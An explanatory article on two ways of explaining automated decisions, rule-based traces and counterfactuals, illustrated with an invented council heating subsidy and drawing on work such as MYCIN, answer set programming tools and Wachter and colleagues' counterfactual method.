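# Explaining decisions by the rules that produced them and by counterfactuals

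## What are the two ways of explaining a decision?

Computer programs decide, or help officials decide, who receives a welfare benefit, a loan or a university place. There are two common ways to explain such a decision to the person it affects. An explanation by rules states the rules the program applied and the facts it applied them to. A counterfactual explanation describes a case similar to the person's that the same program would have decided differently. Explaining by rules is possible only if the program uses explicit rules and someone is willing to disclose them. Finding a counterfactual requires only running the program on altered cases, so counterfactuals have become a standard way to explain programs whose inner workings nobody can read.

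### A heating subsidy and two applicants

Both kinds are easiest to see on a small invented case. A council grants a heating subsidy to applicants who are resident in its area, have low means and are not excluded. Low means is an income of at most 20,000 or receipt of disability benefit. Savings over 16,000 exclude an applicant, unless the applicant is a pensioner. As a program the policy takes four lines, in which the arrow reads "if" and the commas read "and":

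```
subsidy    ←  resident, low means, not excluded
low means  ←  income at most 20,000
low means  ←  disability benefit
excluded   ←  savings over 16,000, not pensioner
```

Real policies look much like this. Under Herefordshire Council's *How savings, investments and property affect your benefits*, people with more than £16,000 in capital cannot claim Housing Benefit unless they receive Guarantee Credit, a payment to pensioners on low incomes.

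Two people apply for the subsidy, and the council refuses both.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | yes | yes |
| Income | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| Disability benefit | no | no |
| Savings | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Pensioner | no | no |

The council refuses Ana on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. She does not have low means, because her income is too high and she has no disability benefit, and her savings also exclude her. Ben has low means, and the council refuses him only because of his savings.

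A *rule-based system* is a program that decides by applying explicit if-then rules to the facts of a case. A rule fires when every condition to the right of its arrow holds. The condition "not pensioner" holds when the program cannot derive "pensioner" from the facts and rules. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) call this default negation in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a survey of explanation methods for one family of rule languages. Ben's exclusion therefore depends partly on what his file does not contain. Programmers use default negation to write exceptions, so a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. If a clerk adds to Ben's file that he is a pensioner, the exclusion disappears and he gets the subsidy.

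### Rules written by hand and models learned from data

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguish three ways organisations automate decisions. Some translate an existing policy into software, as the council does here. Others use machine learning to copy people's informal judgement, such as that of teachers grading essays. Still others have a computer search past records for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and base decisions on the prediction.

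Welfare agencies routinely translate policy into software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) lists the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California among its examples of hand-coded systems. A more ambitious movement, "Rules as Code", aims to turn legislation itself into programs. The French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a language that places each line of code beside the passage of statute it implements so that lawyers can compare the two. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

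If the council had instead trained a model on its caseworkers' past decisions, nobody would have written the four lines above, and the model might not behave as if it followed them. In machine learning, a *feature* is an input that a decision may depend on, such as income or savings, and a case has one value for every feature. A *classifier* is a function that assigns each possible case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and then compare it with a threshold.

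By this definition the council's four rules are a classifier too. A *black-box model* is one whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to read, so that people can study it only through its inputs and outputs. Even a small model can be too complex to read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and it had 941 adjustable weights. The council's four rules are much simpler, but they would still be a black box to Ben if the council kept them secret.

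### Why, and what would have changed it

With the rules in hand, the council can explain Ben's refusal like this: "You live in the area and your income gives you low means. But savings over 16,000 exclude any applicant who is not a pensioner. You have 18,000 and you are not a pensioner, so you are excluded." That answers the question *why did you refuse me?* The counterfactual explanation is shorter: "With savings 2,000 lower, you would have got the subsidy." It answers the question *what would have changed the decision?*

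Wachter and colleagues brought this second form into the debate on automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The general form is that the program returned result *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and all other variables had stayed the same, it would have returned *p*′. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Several counterfactuals can be true of one case. For example, Ben would also have got the subsidy if he had been a pensioner.

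Wachter and colleagues consider it crucial that a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the program, without describing the program's internal logic. For example, suppose a model refuses anyone whose savings exceed their income by more than 1,000. Like the council's rules, it refuses Ben but would grant him the subsidy if his savings were 2,000 lower. The counterfactual is therefore true of both the council's rules and this very different policy, which would have granted Ana the subsidy, while the explanation by rules is true only of the council's.

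In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) similarly distinguish "why" questions from "why not" questions. "Alice is not eligible for a loan because her annual income is $20K" answers a "why" question. Saying that she would have been eligible with an income of $35K answers a "why not" question, because it describes how the decision could be altered.

The two kinds of explanation differ, but sometimes one is nearly a rewording of the other. Wachter and colleagues take an example from the older literature on expert systems, the rule-based advisers of early artificial intelligence. Such a program recommends a tax cut because its preconditions for one are high inflation and a trade deficit, and both are present. This can be restated as two counterfactuals: the program would not recommend the cut if inflation were lower, and it would not do so if there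 were no trade deficit. The restatement works because the rule requires both conditions and no other rule leads to a tax cut.

Ana's case is different because she would not have got the subsidy even if her savings had been 2,000 lower. Her income would still have been 4,000 over the limit. An official who told her that her savings exclude her would nevertheless be giving a correct reason for the refusal. A person can therefore know a true reason for a decision without knowing what would have reversed it.

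An explanation by rules also has to connect the rule to the case. Telling Ben that he falls under the exclusion rule is not enough if he cannot see which of his circumstances brought him under it. Organisations do leave this step out. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 of the statements that online platforms must file in a European Union database when they restrict a user's content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked, but the omission is easy to make because the form is complete once someone has named a rule.

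### Explanations computed afterwards, for one case or for all

If a program records the rules it applies, the explanation by rules comes directly from the procedure that made the decision. A black-box model has no comparable record, so a separate program has to search for a counterfactual by trying altered versions of the case. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate method computes after the decision. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) contrast this with explanation by design, where the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. They judge that explanations by design typically represent the actual decision process more accurately than post-hoc ones.

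Both of Ben's explanations are *local*, meaning they concern one case. A *global explanation* concerns the system's behaviour over all cases. The four rules in the council's program are already a global explanation, and the council could print them on the application form. The owner of a black-box model has no such rules to print. One substitute is a *surrogate model*, a simple model such as a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the black box. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that reasons over such trees, depends on the assumption that the tree reproduces the black box's predictions closely enough, either everywhere or near the case in question.

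In practice most people who receive an explanation of a learned model's decision receive a local, post-hoc one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call algorithms of this kind the most prominent way of gaining an explanation at present. Besides counterfactuals, three of them will come up again:

- *SHAP* is a method of feature attribution, which means that it divides a model's score among the features. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a loan applicant's risk score starts from a base of 0.4; two recent defaults add 0.3, a low income adds 0.2 and a stable job takes off 0.1, which gives 0.8 and a refusal.
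- *LIME*, also a method of feature attribution, runs the black box on slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the results.
- An *anchor* is a rule that covers the case and under which most cases, or all, receive the same decision from the model.

Anchors are easy to mistake for the rules of a rule-based system, but they are summaries of a model's outputs. "Refuse anyone with savings over 16,000 who is not a pensioner" would be a perfect anchor for Ben if a black-box model refused everyone who fits that description, whether or not the model contained such a rule.

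### Two meanings of "justification"

Logicians and philosophers both say a decision ought to have a "justification", but they mean different things by the word. In logic programming, a justification shows how a conclusion follows from the rules. *An Infinitary and a Cyclic Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026) describes it as a graph-like object showing how the truth or falsity of a statement follows from the rules that define it. Eiter and colleagues use the word the same way and count a justification as one type of explanation.

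Elsewhere, to justify a decision is to defend it. A justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws this distinction, and Tajouri and colleagues base their whole framework on it. A bank that tells an applicant "your income is below our threshold" has explained the refusal, but the applicant may well ask why the threshold is set there. The bank then has to give reasons that a reasonable person could accept even while disliking the outcome, for example that the threshold keeps borrowers from taking on debts they cannot repay. Ben could likewise ask the council why it has a savings limit, or why pensioners are exempt from it, and the four rules would not help the council answer.

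From here on, *justification structure* is used only in the logicians' sense, to mean the tree or graph that links a decision to the rules applied, the facts used and the exceptions found not to hold. *Normative justification* means the reasons why a decision, or the rule behind it, is acceptable.

A decision can have either one without the other. Barocas and colleagues describe an assessor who filled in a form to determine whether a sick person qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The assessor entered that the person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A program can apply its rules to that entry without error, and the justification structure will be complete, but nobody would defend the result. Tajouri and colleagues describe the reverse. A company rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent district and says that it hires locally to support the neighbourhood.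 The reason sounds respectable but may hide a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants.

Philosophers also disagree about what a normative justification should defend. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply the term only to the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it may affect. Such a justification must show that the model is reliable and that using it is fair and legitimate. They think experts and institutions should have to show this, since ordinary applicants cannot be expected to audit a model's error rates. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also allow justifications of single outcomes, and argue that the people affected need normative reasons alongside any account of the mechanism.

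France's national university admissions platform, Parcoursup, matches school leavers to courses by a well-known algorithm, and rejected candidates lodge around 23,000 appeals a year with the education authorities. Drawing on surveys and published interviews with parents and teaching staff, Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the official explanations largely fail to address what these candidates dispute. The designers can show how the matching works and that it complies with the law. The candidates mostly accept that it is lawful, but they think a good school record should have earned them the place.

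## How does a rule-based system trace a decision to its reasons?

Users of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, like Parcoursup's candidates, wanted to know why a result was right as well as how the program had reached it. Those systems explained their advice by printing their own rules, which made the steps clear but did little to justify the result. Today's tools follow exceptions and explain refusals better, but a trace of the rules is still an incomplete explanation.

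### MYCIN's answers and Swartout's objection

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could reach the goal, took their conditions as new goals, and asked the doctor when it needed a fact. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN recorded this process in a "history tree" of goals. Under each goal, the tree listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed.

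A doctor could reply to any question from MYCIN by typing WHY. In one consultation, the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and typing WHY displays rule 37. The rule's other conditions are already met, since the organism is known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up one goal and displays the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW traces a finding back to its source. For the finding about oxygen, it displays the rule that produced it. For the gram stain, the trace ends with "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

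The history tree also let MYCIN explain why it had not reached a conclusion. If a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN listed every rule that could have concluded streptococcus. In the example there was only one such rule, and it failed because it required a round organism and the organism was a rod.

In the spring of 1979 William Swartout had medical students and fellows try out a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that some of their questions were about the program's methods, which a printout of its code could answer. They also asked for reasons, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could print that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not the medical reason for doing so. High calcium and digitalis both make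 other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The programmer had needed that fact to write the code, but the code ran without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

MYCIN had the same gap, which Clancey discovered when he tried to teach medical students with its rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to children under eight but leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The order of a rule's conditions could also depend on knowledge that the rule didn't state. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial, and a trace would show this order without the expert's reason for it. Recovering the reasons afterwards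 is hard, because doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

Swartout's remedy was to have one program write another and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, started from medical facts about causes and a set of general principles. One principle was that if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, the advisor should check for the finding and reduce the dose. XPLAIN matched this principle against the causal facts, found that it applied to high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a step for each. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it could then show the causal chain that ends in a dangerous heart rhythm.

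That is a normative justification of the rule, and XPLAIN could produce it because medical facts and a widely shared aim were enough to derive the rule. The council's savings limit is harder to justify this way, because setting it at 16,000 rather than 20,000 depends on budgets and political choice. The council could store its reasons beside the rule, but no program could derive the number from them.

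### Building the trees for Ben and Ana

Numbering the council's rules makes it easier to follow a trace through them:

```
1  subsidy    ←  resident, low means, not excluded
2  low means  ←  income at most 20,000
3  low means  ←  disability benefit
4  excluded   ←  savings over 16,000, not pensioner
```

A grant is the simplest case because one successful rule is enough for each conclusion. If Ben were a pensioner, rule 2 would fire on his income and give "low means". Rule 4 could not fire, so nothing would exclude him, and all three conditions of rule 1 would hold. The justification structure would have "subsidy" at the top, those three conditions below it, and the facts at the bottom.

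Refusals work differently, because the program has no rule for refusing anyone. It refuses Ben by failing to derive "subsidy". This relies on the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that the program cannot derive from its facts and rules counts as false. To explain the refusal, one therefore has to show that every route to a grant fails. Here rule 1 is the only route, and for Ben it fails at one condition:

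```
no subsidy for Ben
└─ rule 1 fails: Ben is excluded
   └─ rule 4 fires
      ├─ savings over 16,000        (fact: 18,000)
      └─ no evidence of pensioner   (no fact, no rule)
```

For Ana it fails at two:

```
no subsidy for Ana
├─ rule 1 fails: Ana does not have low means
│  ├─ rule 2 fails: income over 20,000   (fact: 24,000)
│  └─ rule 3 fails: no evidence of disability benefit
└─ rule 1 also fails: Ana is excluded
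   └─ rule 4 fires
      ├─ savings over 16,000             (fact: 18,000)
      └─ no evidence of pensioner
```

The general pattern is a piece of elementary logic. Suppose a conclusion *p* has *k* rules, and write *B*₁ to *B*ₖ for their lists of conditions. Under the closed-world assumption, *p* holds exactly when at least one list holds in full:

*p* ↔ *B*₁ ∨ *B*₂ ∨ … ∨ *B*ₖ

Negating both sides gives the condition for *p* to fail:

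¬*p* ↔ ¬*B*₁ ∧ ¬*B*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*B*ₖ

Every list must fail, and a list fails as soon as one of its conditions does. "Low means" has two rules, so Ana's tree must show two failures under it. If the council recognised ten kinds of low means, a refusal on this ground would need ten failures, though a grant would still need only one kind to apply.

The leaf "no evidence of pensioner" can mean either that Ben told the council he is 45 or that the form never asked his age. Default negation treats both cases alike, so some rule languages have a second kind of negation for facts that someone has recorded as false. One tool prints "it is not the case that" for a recorded negative and "there is no evidence that" for a missing fact. The difference matters to Ben because the second wording may only mean that his file is incomplete.

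### Three tools and a donkey

The best-developed tools for producing such trees today are for *answer set programming*, a family of rule languages in which a program may have several acceptable outcomes. Each outcome is an *answer set*, a set of statements that the rules support, starting from the facts. To test a candidate set, one deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, then removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if the facts and the simplified rules yield exactly the statements in it.

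One candidate for Ben consists of his three facts (resident, income at most 20,000, savings over 16,000) plus "low means" and "excluded". Rule 1 is removed because it requires "not excluded", and Rule 4 loses its condition about pensioners. From Ben's facts, the remaining rules yield only "low means" and "excluded", so the candidate passes. No other candidate passes, and the council's program has one answer set for each applicant.

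Eiter and colleagues compare the tools on a program with two. The manager of the Bremen Town Musicians sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. This donkey is 25, and any donkey over 10 counts as old. In one answer set the manager sells the donkey, and in the other it is a musician. Suppose the program returns the sale and someone asks why. Three tools give three different answers:

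| Tool | What it gives as support for the sale |
|---|---|
| s(CASP) | It is a donkey and it is old; there is no evidence that it is a musician, on the assumption that the manager sells it |
| xclingo | It is a donkey and it is old |
| xASP2 | It is a donkey and it is old; that it is not a musician appears as an assumption |

Someone who saw only xclingo's answer might think that the donkey's age decided the outcome. The answer from s(CASP) is correctly circular, since the manager sells the donkey because it is not a musician, and it is not a musician because the manager sells it. The rules allow either outcome, so a trace can show that the sale is consistent with them but not why the program returned the sale rather than the outcome in which the donkey is a musician.

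*s(CASP)* works backwards from a query, much as MYCIN did, and its tree is the path of the successful search. It explains negative conclusions by turning the rules inside out before it starts, as Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe. From each rule it generates "dual" rules for the opposite conclusion. For rule 1 of the subsidy program these would be:

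```
no subsidy  ←  not resident
no subsidy  ←  resident, no low means
no subsidy  ←  resident, low means, excluded
```

Each line requires the conditions that the lines above it treat as missing, so the program doesn't search for a second proof when it already has one. The second line covers Ana, but the third cannot, because she does not have low means. Her tree would therefore mention her income and the missing disability benefit but not her savings. If she later qualified for disability benefit and applied again, she would be refused because of her savings, which were already a ground for refusal the first time. If the council had written "not excluded" before "low means" in rule 1, every decision would be the same, but her tree would mention her savings and not her income. Arias and colleagues suggest making it an option to list every derivation, which would take more computing time.

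They tried the tool on a program that encodes almost 80 pages of guidance on treating chronic heart failure. For one patient, the tree supports recommending ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs, with the stage of the disease and a measurement of how well the heart pumps. It also shows that the record has no evidence of past angioedema, a dangerous swelling, or of a current or planned pregnancy. A doctor can check each of these against what they know of the patient. xclingo's tree for the same recommendation omitted these absences.

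In *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020) deliberately left negative conditions out of *xclingo*. In their test case, a light stays off for 20 time steps because nobody does anything. A full explanation would have to list every combination of actions that could have turned it on but did not happen. The programmer can also attach a sentence to each rule or statement, and explanations omit any step without one, so a reader sees "the bulb has been damaged" instead of a line of code.

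*Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) sets out the theory behind the current version of xclingo. Each true statement in an answer set is linked to one rule that produces it, with arrows leading to the statement from that rule's positive conditions. The graph counts as an explanation if no rule is used twice and the arrows form no loops. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that every answer set has at least one such explanation. But the graph contains only true statements, so xclingo cannot explain why "subsidy" is missing from Ben's answer set. It could explain "excluded", which is true of him, by citing his savings, but it would leave out the condition about pensioners, which may be the only thing he can dispute.

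*xASP2* explains both true and false statements. It labels some of them as assumptions, as the graphs in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) already did. As *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) describes, the system first works out what the facts and rules settle by themselves. It then looks for a minimal set of further statements that, if assumed false, allow it to rebuild the whole answer set. For the council's program that set is empty. For the donkey it contains only "musician", so the system can explain why the donkey is not a musician only by saying that it assumed so. When the graph derives that a statement is false, it links the statement to one failed condition in each rule that could have produced it. If two conditions in a rule fail, the graph shows only one of them.

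### The Italian Criminal Code as a program

Legislation suits this approach because it is full of exceptions. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand, including those on personal injury, theft and robbery. Under their encoding, someone who takes an object by using force on the object commits snatch theft, unless there was also violence against the person, in which case the offence is robbery. The exception is a "not" condition, like the council's exemption for pensioners.

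The explanations come from two tools, xclingo and xASP. For an invented injury case, xclingo produced a tree showing that the conclusion that Carlo injured Beatrice rests on two findings, that he caused her a skin lesion and that he intended to harm her. xASP drew a graph for a real judgment in which the court convicted a man of robbery because he held a woman still by pressing on her head while he took her earrings. Across 30 test cases, xclingo took 0.078 seconds on average and xASP took 1.65 seconds, so both were fast enough at this scale.

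Some legal terms have no sharp definition. Whether a case is robbery or snatch theft can depend on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, and the legal code gives no measure of closeness. Dovier and colleagues let the program choose among several levels of closeness, which yields one answer set for each. A photograph of how the victim was carrying a handbag can then serve as a constraint that rules out some levels. As in the donkey example, the trace shows what follows once someone has picked a level, but the judge still has to justify that choice.

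Courts also contradict each other. In 2008 Italy's highest court treated neck pain as an illness, but in 2022 a court in Bari treated it as only pain. The difference matters because personal injury requires an illness. One principle of interpretation favours the higher court, and another favours the later ruling. The program reports the contradiction instead of choosing between them. It also marks conclusions that rest on rules learned from earlier judgments, because in Italy those judgments can guide a court but are not part of the legal code. A lawyer reading the output can therefore tell whether a conclusion comes from the legislature or from a previous case.

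Dovier and colleagues decided against s(CASP), arguing in part that it may return an answer when the program as a whole is inconsistent and has no answer set. Arias and colleagues describe a compiler that guards against this by turning self-contradictory rules into checks that run with every query. They give an example of an inconsistent program that s(CASP) rejects regardless of the query. The criticism therefore does not hold for that kind of program, though one example cannot show that the checks catch every inconsistency. An undetected inconsistency matters for explanation because a tree drawn from an inconsistent program can look sound.

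### How faithful is a trace?

The explanations given by MYCIN and s(CASP) are faithful because they are read off the decision procedure. MYCIN, for example, recorded its steps as it took them. In most answer set tools, a solver finds the answer set by fast search methods that bear little resemblance to a legal argument, and a separate program then reconstructs a derivation. Eiter and colleagues therefore class most of these methods as post-hoc.

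This is less worrying than it would be for a black-box model. When LIME fits a formula to a model's outputs, the formula may be wrong about the model, but each step in an xclingo graph is a rule that is in the program and whose conditions hold in the answer set. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that their method generates all the explanations that fit their definition and no others. The graph may not match the order in which the solver worked, but that order does not affect whether Ben qualifies. What matters for a rule-based decision is that the conclusion follows from the rules, and anyone with the program can check that it does.

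The wording of a trace can still mislead. An early way to generate explanations was to store a sentence beside each piece of code and print it when the code ran. Swartout objected that people can change the code without updating the sentence. The labels in xclingo and the custom phrases in s(CASP) are sentences of this kind. If the council raised the savings limit to 20,000 in rule 4 but left the old label in place, every excluded applicant would receive a valid derivation with the wrong limit in it.

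Faithful traces of the same decision can also differ. Cabalar and Muñiz imagine a row of firing squads, each with a captain and two riflemen, in which either rifleman's shot is enough to signal the next captain. With *n* squads there are 2ⁿ correct explanations of the prisoner's death, over a thousand for ten squads and over a million for twenty. Someone given one explanation cannot tell from it how many others there are, just as Ana could not tell from a tree about her income that her savings were also an obstacle.

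Large programs can also have too many answer sets to explain quickly. In the heart failure program, the query about ACE inhibitors has 1,024 answer sets, because unrelated treatments may or may not be chosen. xclingo took almost two minutes to work through them, while s(CASP), which builds only the part of an answer set needed for the query, took 0.35 seconds. Even a single trace may be too long to read, so the tools let programmers hide steps, and early tests with users suggest that leaving out detail makes reading easier. But if a programmer hides the condition about pensioners because it rarely matters, the people whose decisions depend on it won't see it.

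### Where a rule consumes a score

MYCIN's answer "You said so" shows a limit of every trace. A derivation starts from facts, and any error in them carries through, as with the amputee's form. This is tolerable when the fact can be checked, as Ben can check his savings of 18,000 against his bank statement.

Suppose the council adds a fifth rule, which excludes anyone to whom a learned model gives a fraud score above 0.8. An applicant with a score of 0.83 would get a complete justification structure: no subsidy, because excluded, because the fraud score is over 0.8. The score has the same place in the tree as the savings did, but the applicant has nothing to compare it with, and all the reasons that matter are inside the model. Swartout's system also stopped at operations it could not explain, such as addition. He thought this was usually no problem because the operations were so simple, but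 a fraud model is complex. The council could apply a method such as SHAP to the score and attach the result, but that part of the explanation would depend on the method chosen, unlike the derivation above the score, which anyone can check.

Numbers that experts supply can be just as opaque. Clancey points out that MYCIN's certainty factors combined how probable a diagnosis was with how harmful it would be to miss it. A doctor who saw 0.8 in a trace could not tell how much of that number reflected the evidence.

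### Language models that word traces or state rules

Raw traces are hard for most people to read, so one idea is to have a language model rewrite them. Eiter and colleagues describe a 2024 prototype in which a language model interprets the user's question, a solver finds a minimal set of rules that cannot all hold together, and the language model puts the result into plain language. Work from 2025 connected language models to such solvers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to outside tools. Eiter and colleagues see promise in this, but they call the 2024 work preliminary and consider it an open question whether language models could find the explanations themselves.

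The solver still does the reasoning in this arrangement, and the risk is that rewording changes the meaning. MYCIN built its English from fixed templates for about 60 basic expressions, so it always worded a given rule the same way. A language model without that constraint could easily turn "there is no evidence that Ben is a pensioner" into "Ben is not a pensioner", which reads better but is a stronger claim than the program derived. Keeping the trace alongside the prose lets a caseworker catch the change.

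Language models can also draft the rules. Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode the idea of an object adhering to a victim's body, but it wrote a rule about a different legal question, when the thief gains control of the object. A solver would have applied this rule without error and traced the decision to the wrong law, so the researchers wrote the encoding themselves. Still, a lawyer can read a drafted rule and reject it before a solver uses it.

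That safeguard disappears when a language model decides the case itself and outputs a rule as the reason. In the council's program, Ben would get the subsidy if rule 4 were deleted. If a language model refuses him and outputs "savings over 16,000 exclude anyone who is not a pensioner", nothing in the way the model works forces the refusal to depend on that sentence. The same model could grant the subsidy to the next non-pensioner with 18,000 in savings, even if it outputs the rule before the decision. The council could test the stated rule on many applicants, but this would at best establish it as an anchor. For the rule to govern the decisions, the council would have to give it to a program that executes it.

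## How is a counterfactual found for a black-box model, and what does it leave out?

A council that decides with a black-box model has no rules to trace, so it explains Ben's refusal by searching for the application closest to his own that the model would grant. Someone first has to decide how to measure closeness, and Ben's explanation depends heavily on that decision.

### Searching for the smallest change

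Suppose the council replaces its rules with a scoring model, which grants the subsidy when

```
5 − 0.1 × income − 0.25 × savings  ≥  0
```

with both amounts in thousands. Ben has an income of 15,000 and savings of 18,000, so his score is 5 − 1.5 − 4.5 = −1 and the model refuses him. Anyone can check this formula by hand, which makes it a convenient stand-in for a model that nobody can read.

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. Call Ben's case *x*, the altered case *x*′, the model's score *f* and the score he needs *y*′. The task is to find the *x*′ that minimises

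```
λ × (f(x′) − y′)²  +  d(x, x′)
```

The first part is a penalty for missing the target score, and *d* is the distance between the two cases. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Wachter and colleagues raise it in steps until the altered case comes close enough to the target. Ben's target is 0. If *d* is the sum of the changes in thousands, at λ = 8 the best altered case has savings 3,000 lower, which scores −0.25 and is still refused. The reduction grows to 3,900 at λ = 80 and 3,990 at λ = 800, approaching 4,000, the smallest change that gets Ben a grant.

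Training a neural network adjusts its weights to fit a fixed set of data. This search instead adjusts one case while the weights stay fixed, so the software that trained the network can also find the counterfactual. With a complicated model, the search can get stuck at a case that is better than similar cases but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

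### The choice of distance changes the advice

Adding up the changes is only one way to measure distance. Another is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures disagree about which change is the smallest for Ben:

| Change that brings Ben's score to 0 | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Savings lower by 4,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
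| Income lower by about 1,380 and savings by about 3,450 | 4.83 | 3.71 |
| Income lower by 10,000 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Ben's explanation includes only his savings if distance is measured by the sum of changes, but also his income if it is measured in a straight line. Both explanations are true of the same model. Straight-line distance squares each change, which makes one large change count more than several small ones, so it tends to spread the change over many features. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum because it tends to give *sparse* counterfactuals, which change few features and are easier to explain.

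Features also come in different units, so a change in years of employment can't be added to a change in money without a conversion rate. Wachter and colleagues take the rate from the data by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their own median. A change then counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Suppose this deviation is 6,000 for income among the council's applicants and 2,000 for savings. Lowering Ben's savings by 4,000 now counts as 2, while lowering his income by 10,000 counts as about 1.7, so the explanation switches from savings to income. A neighbouring council using the same formula could still give him the savings explanation, because its applicants are different.

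Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such rates are arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. They think it would be more sensible to measure how much money, effort or time a change takes, but this differs from person to person and the lender seldom knows it.

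A bad choice of distance can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues' network for law students used race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and they looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With straight-line distance on the unscaled features, one student's grade average went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. When they scaled the features and used the sum of the changes as the distance, every grade average stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead.

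The search also gave race, which was coded as 0 or 1, fractional and negative values until the researchers restricted it to those two values. The counterfactuals for both black students then changed their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. The researchers warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### Plausible, actionable and diverse counterfactuals

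A negative grade average is obviously impossible, but other impossibilities are harder to spot. In image recognition, the same kind of search finds changes that make a model label a picture as something else, yet are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues regard them as counterfactuals. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images.

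One remedy is to accept only plausible counterfactuals, meaning altered cases that resemble real ones. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, estimate how common each kind of case is among those with the desired decision, and rule out any below a set limit. Their main concern was fairness between similar people. Two applicants with nearly the same finances might receive very different counterfactuals, one requiring a small rise in income and the other a large rise and further changes. If the first applicant's counterfactual is at distance *D* from them and the two applicants differ by at most ε, the two counterfactuals are guaranteed only to be within 2*D* + 2ε of each other, which is a weak guarantee however alike the applicants are. In their experiments, plausible counterfactuals were more stable than the closest ones.

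A counterfactual is *actionable* if the person could bring it about, and some plausible ones are not. Under the council's old rules, Ben would have got the subsidy if he had been a pensioner. That case is plausible because many people are pensioners, but he cannot become one by next month. Actionability matters for *recourse*, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision in future. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, an early tool that lets users specify which features may change and within what range.

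DiCE also returns several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for being different from each other. For two counterfactuals at distance *D* from each other, its measure of diversity works out as

```
1 − 1 / (1 + D)²
```

Two identical suggestions score 0 for diversity. "Savings lower by 4,000" and "income lower by 10,000" are 14 apart by the sum of changes, in thousands, and score over 0.99. DiCE also penalizes distance from the original case, since otherwise it could make its suggestions diverse by making the changes huge. On four datasets, covering bail, income, credit risk and loans, its suggestions were considerably more diverse than those of earlier methods.

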